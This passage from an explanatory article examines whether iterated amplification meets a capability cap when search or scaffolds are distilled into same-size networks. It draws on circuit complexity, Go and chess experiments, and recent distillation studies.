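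H can compute either of them by expansion into minors. For each number in the top row, H crosses out its row and column and asks a copy for the permanent of what is left. H then multiplies each reply by its number and adds the results. For a table with rows (1, 2, 3), (4, 5, 6) and (7, 8, 9), the three replies are 93, 78 and 67, so the permanent is 1 × 93 + 2 × 78 + 3 × 67 = 450.

A table with 20 rows leads to 2.4 quintillion products at the bottom of the tree. Many of the smaller tables repeat, so H could manage with about a million different ones, but that number doubles with every extra row. The determinant produces an equally large tree, but subtracting multiples of one row from the others clears most of the table, so a table with n rows takes only about n³ steps.

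In 1979, Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no such shortcut, meaning that no polynomial-size arithmetic circuit, built from additions, multiplications and constants, can compute it. This conjecture is known as VP ≠ VNP. Anthropic released a proof on November 23, 2026, as a paper and in machine-checkable form in Lean, and OpenAI released another later that day. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that Anthropic's proof shows the circuit's size must grow at least as fast as exp(c · (log n)^(4/3)) for some constant c. This bound grows faster than any polynomial, but much more slowly than the roughly 2^n operations of the best known method.

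The bound may be very weak at practical sizes. If c were 1, it would require only about half a million operations for a table with 1,000 rows, fewer than the million numbers the circuit has to read.

VP ≠ VNP also doesn't directly apply to neural networks. An arithmetic circuit can only add and multiply, and it has to be correct for all numbers. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture?* (2026) points out that ordinary computers can manipulate strings of 0s and 1s in any way, which gives them many more opportunities for shortcuts. A neural network can also do more than add and multiply, since it can compare numbers, round them or read individual digits.

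We can use one such shortcut to find whether the permanent of a table of whole numbers is odd. The determinant is the same sum as the permanent with some pluses changed to minuses, which never changes whether a sum is odd or even. So the permanent is odd exactly when the determinant is, and the determinant is easy to compute. This is why the new lower bounds exclude arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0.

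Computing the exact permanent is probably still hard for networks. Even for tables of 0s and 1s, it is as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions a fast program can check. If polynomial-size networks could compute it, formulas with many switches between "there is" and "for every" would again reduce to formulas with one. Unlike the result for arithmetic circuits, this argument for hardness rests on a conjecture, namely that no such reduction exists.

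### From worst cases to typical questions

These theorems describe what happens as questions get longer, but they don't give the length at which a particular network will fail. A nine-layer student trained by Christiano and colleagues learned to find distances in directed graphs with 64 vertices, a harder task than reachability. This is consistent with the reachability theorem, which allows success on graphs up to any fixed size. Repeatedly doubling the distance covers a path of 1,000 steps in ten rounds, so a network with a few dozen layers might be deep enough for any graph that people could write down, if it were also wide enough.

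A circuit whose size is polynomial in the length of the question can also be too large to build. For a question of 1,000 tokens, the lemma on short chains of thought covers chains of ten tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 such chains, and the circuit would have to check them all.

Another limitation is that most of the theorems concern the worst case. If a network can't decide reachability, it must get some graphs wrong, but perhaps only strange ones that no one would ask about. In the argument for a cap, HCH would then be outside F, but δ, the share of questions on which the best student disagrees with HCH, could be tiny. He and colleagues likewise call a task inherently serial if no circuit of fixed depth solves every case, but point out that such a circuit may still solve nearly all of them.

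They also give an example where δ is close to its maximum. The input is a long list of rearrangements of five items, each drawn at random from a set of 60, and the task is to find the single rearrangement that results from applying them all in order. A tree can cut the list in half, get the result for each half from a copy and combine the two. If TC⁰ is as limited as researchers believe, circuits of fixed depth can do barely better than guessing, which is right one time in 60. He and colleagues trained small transformers on this kind of task. Without a chain of thought, the transformers' accuracy collapsed once the lists became too long for the number of layers.

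If the permanent has any hard cases, they can't be rare. To keep the numbers small, we use only the remainder after dividing the permanent by some fixed prime above 21. Suppose a student is right about 99% of random tables with 20 rows, and H wants the permanent of a particular table A. H picks a random table B and asks copies of the student about A + B, A + 2B, and so on up to A + 21B. Each of these tables is random on its own, so the chance that any of the 21 replies is wrong is at most 21%. The permanent of A + tB is a polynomial in t of degree 20, so 21 correct values determine it, and setting t to zero gives the answer for A. Repeating this with new random tables makes an error very unlikely. So if no polynomial-size network can handle every table, none can be right on almost all random tables.

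The problem is much easier if no entry is negative and H needs the permanent only to within 1%, because a fast randomised method can estimate it that closely. A task's difficulty can therefore depend on how exact the answer has to be, and many decisions don't need an exact one.

Real people also won't use HCH to evaluate quantified formulas or simulate a computer one step at a time. In the theorems, H can follow any fast strategy, including ones chosen only to make a proof work. Someone comparing transit designs would ask about costs, routes and risks. A network might find good shortcuts for all of these, but no theorem about PSPACE or NL establishes whether it would.

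A question with a short answer can still be hard, however. "Which design is better?" has a one-bit answer, as do the questions of whether one node can be reached from another and whether a quantified formula is true. If a student could always tell whether the permanent of a table of 0s and 1s with 20 rows is greater than a given number, H could find the exact permanent with 62 such questions, by halving the range each time. Those one-bit answers must therefore be almost as hard to compute as the permanent itself.

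## Did repeated rounds of distillation meet a cap in experiments?

The original experiments on iterated amplification could not have met a cap, because the network could represent everything their tasks required. Game-playing programs provide a harder test. Since 2017, developers have distilled search into networks for Go and chess, but the networks still play much worse alone than with search. The size of the networks may explain part of this gap, but so may their training methods and data.

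### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested five tasks, one of which was the permutation task. In the other four, the student had to:

- find the value of one variable in a list of definitions, each of which gives a number or combines two other variables;
- add up a function's values over all six-digit binary strings that match a pattern such as `0**1*0`, where a star stands for either digit;
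- find the distance between two vertices in a directed graph;
- find the label of the tree that contains a given vertex, when there are several separate trees with one labelled vertex in each.

In the pattern task, H replaces the first star with a 0 and asks a copy of the student for the sum, then does the same with a 1 and adds the two answers. Repeating this until no stars remain takes 64 look-ups for a pattern of six stars, while the student has to give the sum directly.

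Each task had a size, such as the number of vertices in the graph. The size started at 8 and went up whenever the student could predict at least 85% of its teacher's answers, until it reached 64. The nine-layer network stayed the same throughout.

As a control, Christiano and colleagues trained the same network on the true answers, again with gradually growing tasks. The control learned all five tasks only slightly faster than amplification did. Amplification used about twice as much computation per question because it had to produce its own training answers, and each took three to ten calls to the student and to H′. But it called H at most 24,000 times per task, while the control used tens of millions of true answers.

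Because of this control, we can't tell from the study whether a cap exists. The network learned all five tasks from true answers, so some setting of its weights performs each task, and δ (the share of questions on which the best possible student disagrees with HCH) was small in every case. A cap could have appeared only on a task that the network failed to learn even from true answers.

The control bears on a separate worry, that training might stall below the best member of F because each student learns from answers built on its predecessor's mistakes. On these tasks the mistakes did little harm, since the student ended up about as accurate as one trained only on correct answers.

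In the permutation task, the student always trailed its teacher, and the teacher slightly trailed the student one level below. The same network could learn the task from true answers, so neither gap is a sign that the network was too small.

### AlphaGo Zero with and without search

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes a version of AlphaGo Zero that trained for 40 days on 29 million games against itself. Its network had 40 residual blocks, which are small groups of layers, and stayed the same size throughout training.

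The finished AlphaGo Zero program, with five seconds of search per move, reached 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. The network alone, always playing its highest-probability move, reached 3,055. By the Elo formula, it would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

Distillation had still captured a lot of playing strength. Without search, the network rated only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, the program that beat the European champion in 2015 using search on 176 graphics processors.

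The gap shows that search still made the program's moves much better after 40 days, so the loop had not reached a fixed point. This fits Yudkowsky's remark that training captures only some of what search reveals. But only one network played without search in the tournament, so the result can't show whether a larger network, or the same network trained differently, would have narrowed the gap.

The comparison also makes distillation look worse than it was. In Silver and colleagues' first training run, the search that supplied the training targets took about 0.4 seconds per move, compared with five seconds in the tournament, so the network probably learned from a weaker player than the one it was rated against. During training, the network also only had to guide the search, not play well alone, whereas in iterated amplification the student's own answers are the final output.

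A recent chess program shows how much search length matters. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained a network with 6.3 million weights for two and a half days on eight graphics processors, using AlphaZero's method, a version of AlphaGo Zero's that also works for chess.

| Searches per move | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 1,658 |
| 100 | 2,456 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 |
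| 100,000 | 3,251 |

The network is almost 1,600 points weaker than the program with the longest search. During training, however, the program used between 300 and 800 searches per move. The player the network learned to imitate was therefore probably rated between 2,456 and 2,925, roughly 800 to 1,270 points above the network. That gap is still large, but the network was small and its training run was short.

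### Chess without search

In both of these programs the teacher changes as the student improves. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, avoided this complication by distilling a fixed teacher, the chess engine Stockfish 16. They gave Stockfish 50 milliseconds to evaluate each legal move in positions from 10 million human games, which produced 15.3 billion values. They then trained transformers of three sizes to predict these values. To choose a move, their program runs the network once for every legal move and plays the one with the best predicted value, without looking further ahead.

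The table also includes two programs that learned by playing against themselves, AlphaZero and its open-source counterpart Leela Chess Zero. These ratings come from a single tournament and are not comparable with Braun's.

| Player | Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million weights | 2,025 | 88.9% |
| Transformer, 136 million weights | 2,259 | 94.5% |
| Transformer, 270 million weights | 2,299 | 95.4% |
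| AlphaZero, network choosing moves alone | 1,777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, 400 search steps | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, network choosing moves alone | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, 400 search steps | 2,858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16 (the transformers' teacher) | 2,711 | 99.8% |

The largest transformer played at grandmaster level in fast online games against people, but it was rated 412 points below its teacher, Stockfish. Going from 9 million to 136 million weights added 234 points, or about 60 for each doubling. The next doubling added only 40. If every further doubling also added 40, the network would need around 300 billion weights to match Stockfish.

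Such an extrapolation isn't reliable, and even the order of the two larger networks is in doubt. *CHSM8* (October 2026) reported new matches between these networks and a weakened version of Stockfish, in which the 136-million-weight network was rated 2,584 and the 270-million-weight network 2,505. Ruoss and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger networks would close the gap.

A larger network couldn't fix all of the transformers' weaknesses, because some come from their input and training data. Their input is the current position without the earlier moves, so they can't detect when a position is about to occur for the third time, which allows a draw. The training data also gives every forced win a value of 100%. A network that has learned this perfectly rates a mate in three moves the same as a mate in five, and it may switch between plans until it makes a mistake. Ruoss and colleagues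 added a workaround for each problem, but the program still couldn't plan ahead to avoid repetitions.

### Is it the size, the training or the data?

When a student falls short of its teacher, the cause is a size limit if no setting of its weights would do better. If a better setting exists, the cause is a training limit when the training method doesn't find it, or a data limit when the examples are too few, or of the wrong kind, to lead training to it.

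Experiments can rule out a size limit by finding a better setting for the same network, but confirming a limit is much harder. When a larger network does better, the smaller one may have lacked the capacity, or the larger one may be easier to train.

Ruoss and colleagues found a data limit when they used only 10,000 games. Networks with 7 million weights or more began to overfit, fitting the training positions more and more closely but getting worse on new ones. This didn't happen with 100,000 games, and none of the three main networks overfitted the full data set.

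A shortage of training data can easily look like a limit set by model size. In *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025), a transformer trained on 10,000 games found the right move in 23% of positions with two layers and 22% with sixteen. With ten times as many games, it reached 37% with four layers and did no better with eight. Someone who had varied only the number of layers, using the 10,000 games, might have concluded that transformers can't get past 23%.

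The same experiments included a model that learned to predict several future positions and moves as well as the next move. On the 10,000 games, its accuracy rose from 12% with one layer to 43% with sixteen. So extra layers were useful once the training target changed. (This model is a diffusion model, which refines its answer over several passes, so extra computation may explain part of the improvement.)

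Changing how training scores errors can also help. The transformers of Ruoss and colleagues sort each move's value into one of 128 bins. An ordinary label marks one bin as correct and treats all the others as equally wrong, even its neighbours. *Stop Regressing* (2024) instead spread each label over neighbouring bins. On puzzles, a 270-million-weight transformer trained with ordinary labels had beaten AlphaZero only when AlphaZero played without search. With the new labels, it caught up with AlphaZero using a 400-step search, so some of the earlier shortfall came from how it was trained. In full games, though, the transformer of Ruoss and colleagues was 171 points behind AlphaZero with search, despite solving almost the same share of puzzles.

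The number of weights is also only a rough measure of capacity. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduces a transformer that treats each square of the board as a unit of input and can adapt its attention to the way pieces move. Its 191-million-weight network chooses a move in a single pass. The network reached a rating of 2,374, compared with 2,299 for the 270-million-weight transformer, and used about one fifty-sixth of the computation per move.

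This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the network's design, because the network also had a different teacher, Leela's search. But Monroe and colleagues ran a controlled test with small networks of about 4 million weights, changing only how the network represents positions on the board. The new method added 83 Elo points over the simplest alternative. A cap measured on one network might therefore not apply to another with the same number of weights.

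### Training the same network further

*Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) asked how much the released Chessformer network could improve without being made larger. The paper points out that imitating a search is not ideal preparation for playing without one, because a search divides its effort among several moves, while the network alone has to choose one. The training games also came from a player with search, so the network alone reaches positions that were rare in those games.

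They therefore trained the network for another 2,000 steps on games it played against itself without search. The best version gained about 17 Elo points, with a margin of error of 8, and scored 52% against the original over 1,000 games. Miłosz and colleagues caution that picking the best of many versions probably inflates this figure. The small gain may not mean that the network was close to its size limit, because 2,000 steps is a short run and the method mostly promoted moves the network already ranked second or third. It never recovered a correct move to which the original network gave a probability below 5%.

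In another test, they trained a copy of the network directly on puzzle solutions. Its accuracy on puzzles it had not seen before rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, which cut its failures almost in half, so the network's size can't explain all of the original failures. But the copy lost 258 Elo points in full games. Miłosz and colleagues attribute the drop to training on a fixed set of positions instead of those that arise in the network's own games. The test doesn't show whether one set of weights could solve the extra puzzles and still play full games as well as before.

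The original network's accuracy falls as the winning line gets longer. It solves 99.9% of mate-in-one puzzles, 92.6% of mate-in-three puzzles and 58.0% of mate-in-five puzzles. We would expect this decline if a single pass had too few steps for the longer lines. But the extra self-play raised accuracy on mate-in-four puzzles from 77% to 81% without adding any layers, so the original training accounts for at least part of the decline.

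Miłosz and colleagues also cite a study of a smaller network from the same family. On some puzzles, its middle layers computed the winning move, but the last layer replaced it with a safer one. In those cases the network had enough capacity to find the answer, but its training had left it with a tendency to override that answer.

### Loops that level off

The closest thing to a measured cap comes from simpler games. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) ran AlphaZero's loop of search and distillation on Connect Four and Pentago, a game in which players try to get five pieces in a row. They trained networks of many sizes, with layers between 4 and 256 units wide, each until further training made little difference.

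The strength at which a player levelled off depended on the size of its network. If player A has a network with N_A weights and player B one with N_B, A's expected share of the points is approximately

1 / (1 + (N_B / N_A)^0.88).

A player whose network is twice as large as its opponent's should therefore score about 65%. In Connect Four, this trend continued until the players were within ten Elo points of a perfect player and had almost no room to improve.

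This matches the argument for a cap, which predicts that repeated rounds bring each network to a level that depends on its size. However, the players used search during the matches, so the ratings measure the network and search together. That combination corresponds to the teacher in iterated amplification. A network may also stop improving before training finds its best weights.

Results from two other games show that such a plateau can be misleading. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, trained networks on Checkers and Oware, a game about capturing seeds. Larger networks played better up to a certain size, but worse beyond it. A size limit can't explain this decline, because the networks differed only in width, and a wider one could exactly copy a narrower one by setting its extra weights to zero.

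Neumann and Gros trace the problem to how often different positions appear in the training games. In Checkers and Oware, many different lines of play lead to the same few endings, so late positions come up unusually often. The larger networks became better at judging these and worse at judging early positions, which matter more for winning. A second set of Oware players, trained with different settings, reached higher ratings than the first set ever had.

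## Can a same-size model absorb the gains of many calls?

A chess program's search is separate software that developers wrote for chess. A language model can do most of the work itself, because it can answer subquestions, combine the replies and, after more training, answer alone. Researchers can therefore test the claim that the argument for a cap most depends on, that a network of fixed size cannot absorb what many calls to it achieve. Gai, Block and Risteski published such a test in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (October 2026). They report that students usually fell well short of a teacher built from a model of their own size. They conclude that the students could not represent what the teacher computed, though this explanation is less certain than the gap itself, which is well documented.

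### Brackets and boxes

Gai and colleagues first trained a small transformer, with two layers and 680,000 weights, on correct examples of a task. The teacher is this base model together with a harness that calls it many times. The harness records a trace of the steps it tries, including any it takes back. A student of the same size then learns to write such traces from beginning to end. In the final test, the student works without the harness or the verifier that scored the teacher's steps.

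One task is to write a string of 64 brackets of four types so that each opening bracket has a matching partner in the right place. The other is Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box onto a target, played here on a 5 × 5 grid with up to three walls. Each task has a familiar version, with the same mix as the training examples, and an unfamiliar one. In the unfamiliar bracket task, the rarest type of bracket becomes the most common, and the unfamiliar Sokoban puzzles tend to need longer solutions.

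After each step, the backtracking harness estimates how likely the base model is to finish correctly from there. If a move cuts that chance from 80% to 20%, the harness takes it back with 75% probability. For Sokoban, Gai and colleagues also used A*, a standard search method that always continues from the position found so far with the lowest sum of moves made and distance left between box and target. The base model only narrows the search, by picking the two most promising moves in each position.

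The A* teacher solved 99% of familiar puzzles and 98% of unfamiliar ones, and the backtracking teacher solved 76.5% and 60.5%. Students that trained only on traces did worse than the base model without any harness. Other students, which started from the base model's weights and trained on a mix of traces and correct examples, performed about as well as they had before that training.

Gai and colleagues tried to rule out a poor training recipe as the cause of the students' shortfall. They varied the share of correct examples from 0 to 100%, the length of training from 3,000 to 8,000 steps and the number of traces from 1,000 to 20,000. They also compared four trace formats and drew some of the puzzles from the unfamiliar version. For the backtracking students, accuracy rose quickly as correct examples went from none to 30% of the data, then stayed near the base model's level. Training on twenty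 times as many traces barely changed their accuracy. No setting brought a student of this size up to its teacher's level, so a shortage of traces is unlikely to explain the gap.

### Larger students and easier harnesses

Gai and colleagues trained students with between 0.10 and 11.5 million weights. The larger students did better, as we would expect if the smaller ones were limited by their size. On Sokoban with A*, the gap to the teacher shrank from 65 to 13 points, although no student closed it. With backtracking, the largest students outperformed the teacher on both versions of the puzzle.

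But a student may overtake the teacher without having absorbed the teacher's search. The model inside the teacher stayed at 680,000 weights, while the largest backtracking student on Sokoban had eight times as many. A larger network may be better at solving the puzzle directly. A comparison with equally large networks trained only on correct solutions would help separate the two explanations.

Gai and colleagues also kept the student's size fixed and made the harness easier to imitate. In this version, a verifier checks each bracket, and when it finds a mistake, the harness deletes the last four brackets and the model writes them again. The student learns to write a marker that requests the deletion, so it has to detect its own mistakes.

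| Model | Familiar strings | Unfamiliar strings |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 94.7% | 65.0% |
| Teacher with a perfect verifier | 99.6% | 87.3% |
| Student, traces from familiar strings | 96.6% | 54.3% |
| Student, one quarter of traces unfamiliar | 97.0% | 67.7% |
| Student, half of traces unfamiliar | 95.7% | 68.0% |
| Student, random mistakes inserted | 96.3% | 68.3% |
| Student, mistakes from familiar strings inserted | 93.3% | 69.7% |

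Gai and colleagues describe the student as matching its teacher on familiar strings. But the best student closes only about half of the gap to the teacher with a perfect verifier, and on unfamiliar strings it remains almost 20 points behind.

The table also shows how much accuracy depends on the training data. All the students have the same size, but their accuracy on unfamiliar strings ranges from 54.3% to 69.7%, so the weaker ones cannot have reached the limit of their size. The last two students never imitated the teacher. Instead, they learned to undo mistakes that Gai and colleagues had put into correct strings. They did at least as well on unfamiliar strings as the students trained on the teacher's traces.

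### Nineteen steps out of twenty

In another experiment, Gai and colleagues varied how much the model writes. The task was to evaluate expressions with 20 arithmetic operators, keeping only the remainder after division by 11. Each step finds the leftmost part that can be computed and replaces it with its value. They trained three-layer transformers with about 2.5 million weights to write a certain number of these steps and then the answer.

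The harness sampled 16 versions of the next step from the model, and a checker with access to the correct steps accepted a right one. With this help, accuracy was high however many steps the model had learned to write. Models that wrote only a few steps did badly on their own. Unaided accuracy jumped between 18 and 19 steps, and from 19 onwards it matched accuracy with the harness.

This fits the idea that a longer chain of thought gives a model more capacity, but the jump comes at an odd place. After 18 steps, two operators are left, so the model has to work out something like 7 × 4 + 9 in one go. There are fewer than 50,000 expressions with three numbers from 0 to 10 and two operators, and 2.5 million weights should be enough to store all the answers. The model probably failed because its training had not taught it to do the last two steps at once, even though some setting of its weights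 could do so.

### A tree of 85 calls

Gai and colleagues then moved to competition mathematics, using Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 1.7 billion weights, with its built-in thinking mode switched off. Their harness, Branching, arranges the calls in a tree. Each call at the bottom writes a solution. Each call higher up reads several solutions and writes a new one, and the solution at the top is the final answer. With four branches and three levels of merging, this takes 64 + 16 + 4 + 1 = 85 calls. Every call works on the whole problem, whereas in HCH each person would pass on smaller questions.

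The model solved about 31% of 500 test problems on its own and 43.6% with a tree of 85 calls. Gai and colleagues trained a student by joining the solutions from a successful run into one transcript and teaching the same model to write it all in one go. The student recovered most of the teacher's gain when the trees were small. As the trees grew, the teacher kept improving, but the student levelled off near 36%, and its accuracy collapsed when the tree had three levels of merging.

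Most runs trained only an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the model. A larger adapter added 2.2 points, which could easily be chance with 500 problems. Training all of the model's weights didn't close the gap either. But when Gai and colleagues used a student with 4 billion weights instead, it overtook the teacher. As with Sokoban, the larger model may have started out better at the task.

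Another study found that small students benefit less from large groups of models. In *AgentArk*, Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026) had 5, 10 or 20 copies of a 32-billion-weight model debate problems, then trained smaller models on the debates. An 8-billion-weight student improved modestly as the number of debaters grew, but a 0.6-billion-weight student gained nothing from more than five debaters and sometimes got worse. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the smaller student's limited capacity. However, the larger debates also produced longer and more varied reasoning, so the student's difficulty may have been in learning from that material rather than in representing good answers.

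Some traces are too long for a student to imitate. Gai and colleagues also tried Branching with QED-Nano, a model with 4 billion weights that writes mathematical proofs. Trees of five to seven calls did not clearly improve on a single call. A tree of 40 calls did, but a typical transcript ran to about 1.4 million tokens, more than five times what the model can read at once, so they trained no student on it. Distillation in iterated amplification would not face this obstacle, because its training data leaves out the intermediate steps.

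### What the gaps measure

Gai and colleagues' student models had to reproduce the teacher's working, which iterated amplification doesn't require. A network that can't write out a convincing A* search might still find the solution by a shorter route, as Christiano and colleagues expect distilled students to do. Premise 3 of the argument for a cap concerns only answers, so a failure to reproduce the working is weak evidence for that premise.

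The base model offers more direct evidence. It had trained on correct solutions, without any search, and it also remained below the teachers. More training on correct examples alone didn't improve it much. A size limit would explain both this and the better results of larger students, but a training limit might too.

Gai and colleagues explain the gaps with their theorem about searching a graph, but the theorem isn't enough by itself. It covers only students with a very short chain of thought, and their own students write much more. A backtracking trace has two tokens for every step of the search, and a mathematics transcript contains up to 85 solutions. A student that can write out a whole search could in principle carry it out one look-up at a time, as the harness does. The theorem also describes what happens as graphs get larger, while a 5 × 5 grid with at most three walls has only about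 25 million possible layouts.

In the mathematics experiment, the student did worst when it had to write the longest traces. This suggests that long traces are hard to learn or to write without mistakes. If the problem were too few written steps in which to compute the answer, longer traces should have helped.

The teachers also had help from outside programs that the students lacked. One verifier for the bracket task checks without error whether the string so far is correct, and one for Sokoban runs a complete search to check whether the puzzle can still be solved. A student has to do this checking itself or manage without it. Some of the teacher's advantage therefore comes from these programs rather than from calling the same model many times.

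In one version of the backtracking harness, as with AlphaGo Zero, the students learned from a weaker teacher than the one they had to match. During the teacher's test, this harness scored a position by letting the base model finish the task 1,000 times and counting the successes. It let the model finish only once when making the students' training data, so a position from which the model usually succeeds could get a score of zero by bad luck.

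Random errors of this kind can make learning from a fixed set of examples much harder. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) proves that when the teacher's behaviour is noisy, the difficulty can grow exponentially with the length of the task. Methods in which the teacher responds to the student's own attempts can avoid this growth, but Gai and colleagues didn't test any.

The paper's conclusion depends partly on the assumption, acknowledged in an appendix, that the student's capacity is the main limit on distillation. The paper uses plain imitation because it is provably optimal when capacity is not a constraint. A lasting gap might then mean that the student cannot represent the teacher's full behaviour. But the student might still be able to represent equally good answers that imitation fails to find.

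### Imitating a teacher outside F

Two of the same researchers, Gai and Risteski, had studied this possibility a few months earlier. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (Zhang, Gai and colleagues, 2026) proves that a student can fail to learn from a perfect teacher even when some setting of the student's weights would let it answer perfectly.

Suppose a teacher solves 99 out of 100 problems with a method the student cannot carry out, and solves the remaining one with a longer method that the student could use for all of them. Most of the examples then show the student something it can't do, and only one in a hundred shows it what it needs. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the expected share of wrong answers is at least about

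min(1, C · log M / N).

Here N is the number of examples and M is the number of students that training can choose between. C measures how rarely the teacher gives the answers that the best student would give. When the student can represent the teacher, C is 1. In the example, C is 100, so the student needs about a hundred times as many examples as it would if C were 1. The proof uses questions with one-step answers, so the difficulty doesn't come from mistakes accumulating over a long text.

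With some teachers, better imitation leads to worse answers even when data is unlimited. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with points on a plane. The teacher's answers scatter around (−2, 2), and an answer is correct if its second coordinate is not negative. One kind of student can centre its answers only on points whose first coordinate is zero. Its closest match to the teacher is (0, 2), where about 98% of its answers are correct. Another kind can centre its answers only on points whose two coordinates are equal. Its closest match is (0, 0), where only half of its answers are correct. Centring them on (4, 4) would imitate the teacher less closely but make almost all of them correct.

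When the teacher lies outside F, a student can stop improving while it is still much worse than the best member of F. This depends on how the teacher's habits that the student can't copy relate to getting the right answer. If the student only fails to copy the teacher's brevity, it loses little accuracy.

Alternatively, the student can answer first and have the teacher rate the answer, which is called online imitation. Zhang and colleagues split the teacher's rating into α times the answer's correctness plus other preferences, such as for short answers. Suppose that, among students with nearly the best ratings, these other preferences can favour a less accurate student by at most δ. Then a student whose average rating is within ε of the best has an accuracy at most (ε + δ) / α below that of the most accurate student. With α = 10, ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.3, the gap is at most five percentage points.

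*Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that common online methods can also fail when the student cannot represent the teacher, and it gives an algorithm with the best possible guarantee under certain conditions.

Zhang and colleagues also ran experiments with a teacher that the student could certainly represent, a copy of the student's own starting model trained with reinforcement learning. On an arithmetic puzzle and two sets of mathematics problems, plain imitation brought the student up to this teacher's accuracy, and online imitation added nothing. Plain imitation fell well short when the examples came from a much stronger model or from a set of correct solutions. This supports Gai and colleagues in one respect, since a lasting gap does suggest that the student cannot represent the teacher.

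But the choice of teacher can matter a lot for the same student. In a further test, a student model with 1.5 billion weights started at 25.0% on competition problems. Online imitation of one teacher with 7 billion weights raised its score to 27.1%, while imitation of another teacher of the same size raised it to 32.8%. Someone who had tried only the first teacher might have mistaken 27.1% for the student's limit.

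### Absorbing written steps

The order of a network's training examples can matter just as much. Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, studied how a network can learn to skip steps it used to write down. They say a network has internalized a slow procedure if another setting of the same weights gives the same output for every input in less time. Perfect distillation of an amplified model into a network of the same size would meet this definition.

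One task studied by Tsilivis and colleagues is to keep a running total and record only its remainder after division by some number n. If n is 7 and the inputs are 3, 5 and 6, the totals are 3, 1 and 0. Four-layer networks had to give the final total after 15, 20 or 25 inputs. They failed when trained only on final totals, but succeeded when they learned to write down every total along the way. The researchers then removed the written totals from the training examples one at a time. Many networks learned to give the final total without writing any of the earlier ones, and in some cases a single layer was enough.

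So the networks trained only on final totals were large enough for the task. With roughly the same number of weights, wide networks absorbed the steps more reliably than deep ones, so they probably didn't carry out one step per layer.

Tsilivis and colleagues also prove that gradual removal works for a simplified one-layer transformer. The task is to decide whether a hidden subset of the input bits contains an odd number of 1s. Finding the right bits directly is believed to be computationally hard, but the written steps reveal them one at a time. The proof concerns finding the weights rather than what a network can represent, because this transformer has a built-in function that distinguishes odd totals from even ones.

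Size still seems to matter in some of their experiments. Networks were less able to absorb running totals when n was 11 or 13 than when it was 14, 15 or 16. Tsilivis and colleagues suspect that primes are harder because they can't be split into smaller factors. When n is 15, for example, a network can track the remainders for 3 and 5 separately and combine them at the end, which takes less width. Wider networks did succeed more often.

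Each time the networks stopped writing out another step, they also became less accurate on inputs with a different mix of numbers from the training data. They had apparently learned shortcuts that worked for the training mix instead of fully internalizing the procedure. In iterated amplification, this could cause trouble in the next round, when H might ask the student subquestions that differ from its training questions.

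*From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024) introduced the method of removing steps gradually and applied it to multiplying 11-digit numbers with GPT-2 Small, an early language model. This was faster than writing out the steps but less accurate. According to Tsilivis and colleagues, attempts on more complex reasoning problems have had mixed results.

### When the harness stops helping

*Training with Harnesses* (Zhao, Ma and Zhang, 2026) gives the clearest case of a language model absorbing its own harness. The student, Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, wrote answers on its own. A frozen copy of the original model, which could also read what the harness had produced, then assigned a probability to each word. Training adjusted the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the copy's. The student therefore learned from its own attempts, unlike the students of Gai and colleagues.

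For competition mathematics, the harness makes two calls, one to write a plan and one to solve the problem using that plan. Before training, it raised the share of problems solved in a single attempt from 25.6% to 43.5%. After training, the harness no longer helped, as the student solved 69.5% of problems at least once in eight attempts without it and 69.1% with it.

This success owes a lot to information from outside the model. During training, the planning call could read a correct solution, which it can't do in normal use. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers and used no harness, reached 66.6%, so the harness added only about three points. Zhao and colleagues report the best score reached during training, which may overstate the results of all the methods.

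Zhao and colleagues also tested a model on classifying chemical reactions. The base model was right 30.1% of the time alone and 79.0% of the time with a harness that looked up similar examples. Reinforcement learning on labelled examples raised the model's accuracy to 90.0% without any harness, and Zhao and colleagues' method raised it to 90.8%. The model's size therefore didn't cause the large initial gap between its accuracy alone and its accuracy with the harness.

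A harness with two calls is much easier to absorb than a tree with 85, and Zhao and colleagues note that no training can absorb live access to outside tools. Their experiment is closer to iterated amplification in one way: the harness always used the latest version of the student, whereas Gai and colleagues distilled each teacher only once. That single distillation raised the student's mathematics score from 31% to about 36%. Iterated amplification would then build a new tree from this better student.

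A second tree might improve the student again. The smallest trees look like the best candidates for repeated rounds, since the student recovered most of their gain and the method of Christiano and colleagues needs only a modest improvement each time. If the student stopped improving after several rounds while its tree stayed ahead, that would look like the cap in the permutation example. In the experiment of Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, progress ended when the student caught up with its harness. To go further, it would have needed a better harness, whether or not its network could have learned more.

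## Does letting the model grow remove the cap?

The argument for a cap depends on training the same network in every round. Developers can instead give the next student more weights or layers when the current one stops improving.

ALBA, an alignment proposal Christiano published in 2016, already allowed the model to grow. It alternates between amplifying an agent and training a new agent under the amplified one's supervision. It assumes that developers can make the learner more capable as the process goes on by raising a parameter, such as the model's capacity. The parameter is mainly there for safety, because each new agent has to be weak enough for its overseer to supervise, but raising it can also expand F, the set of functions the network can represent.

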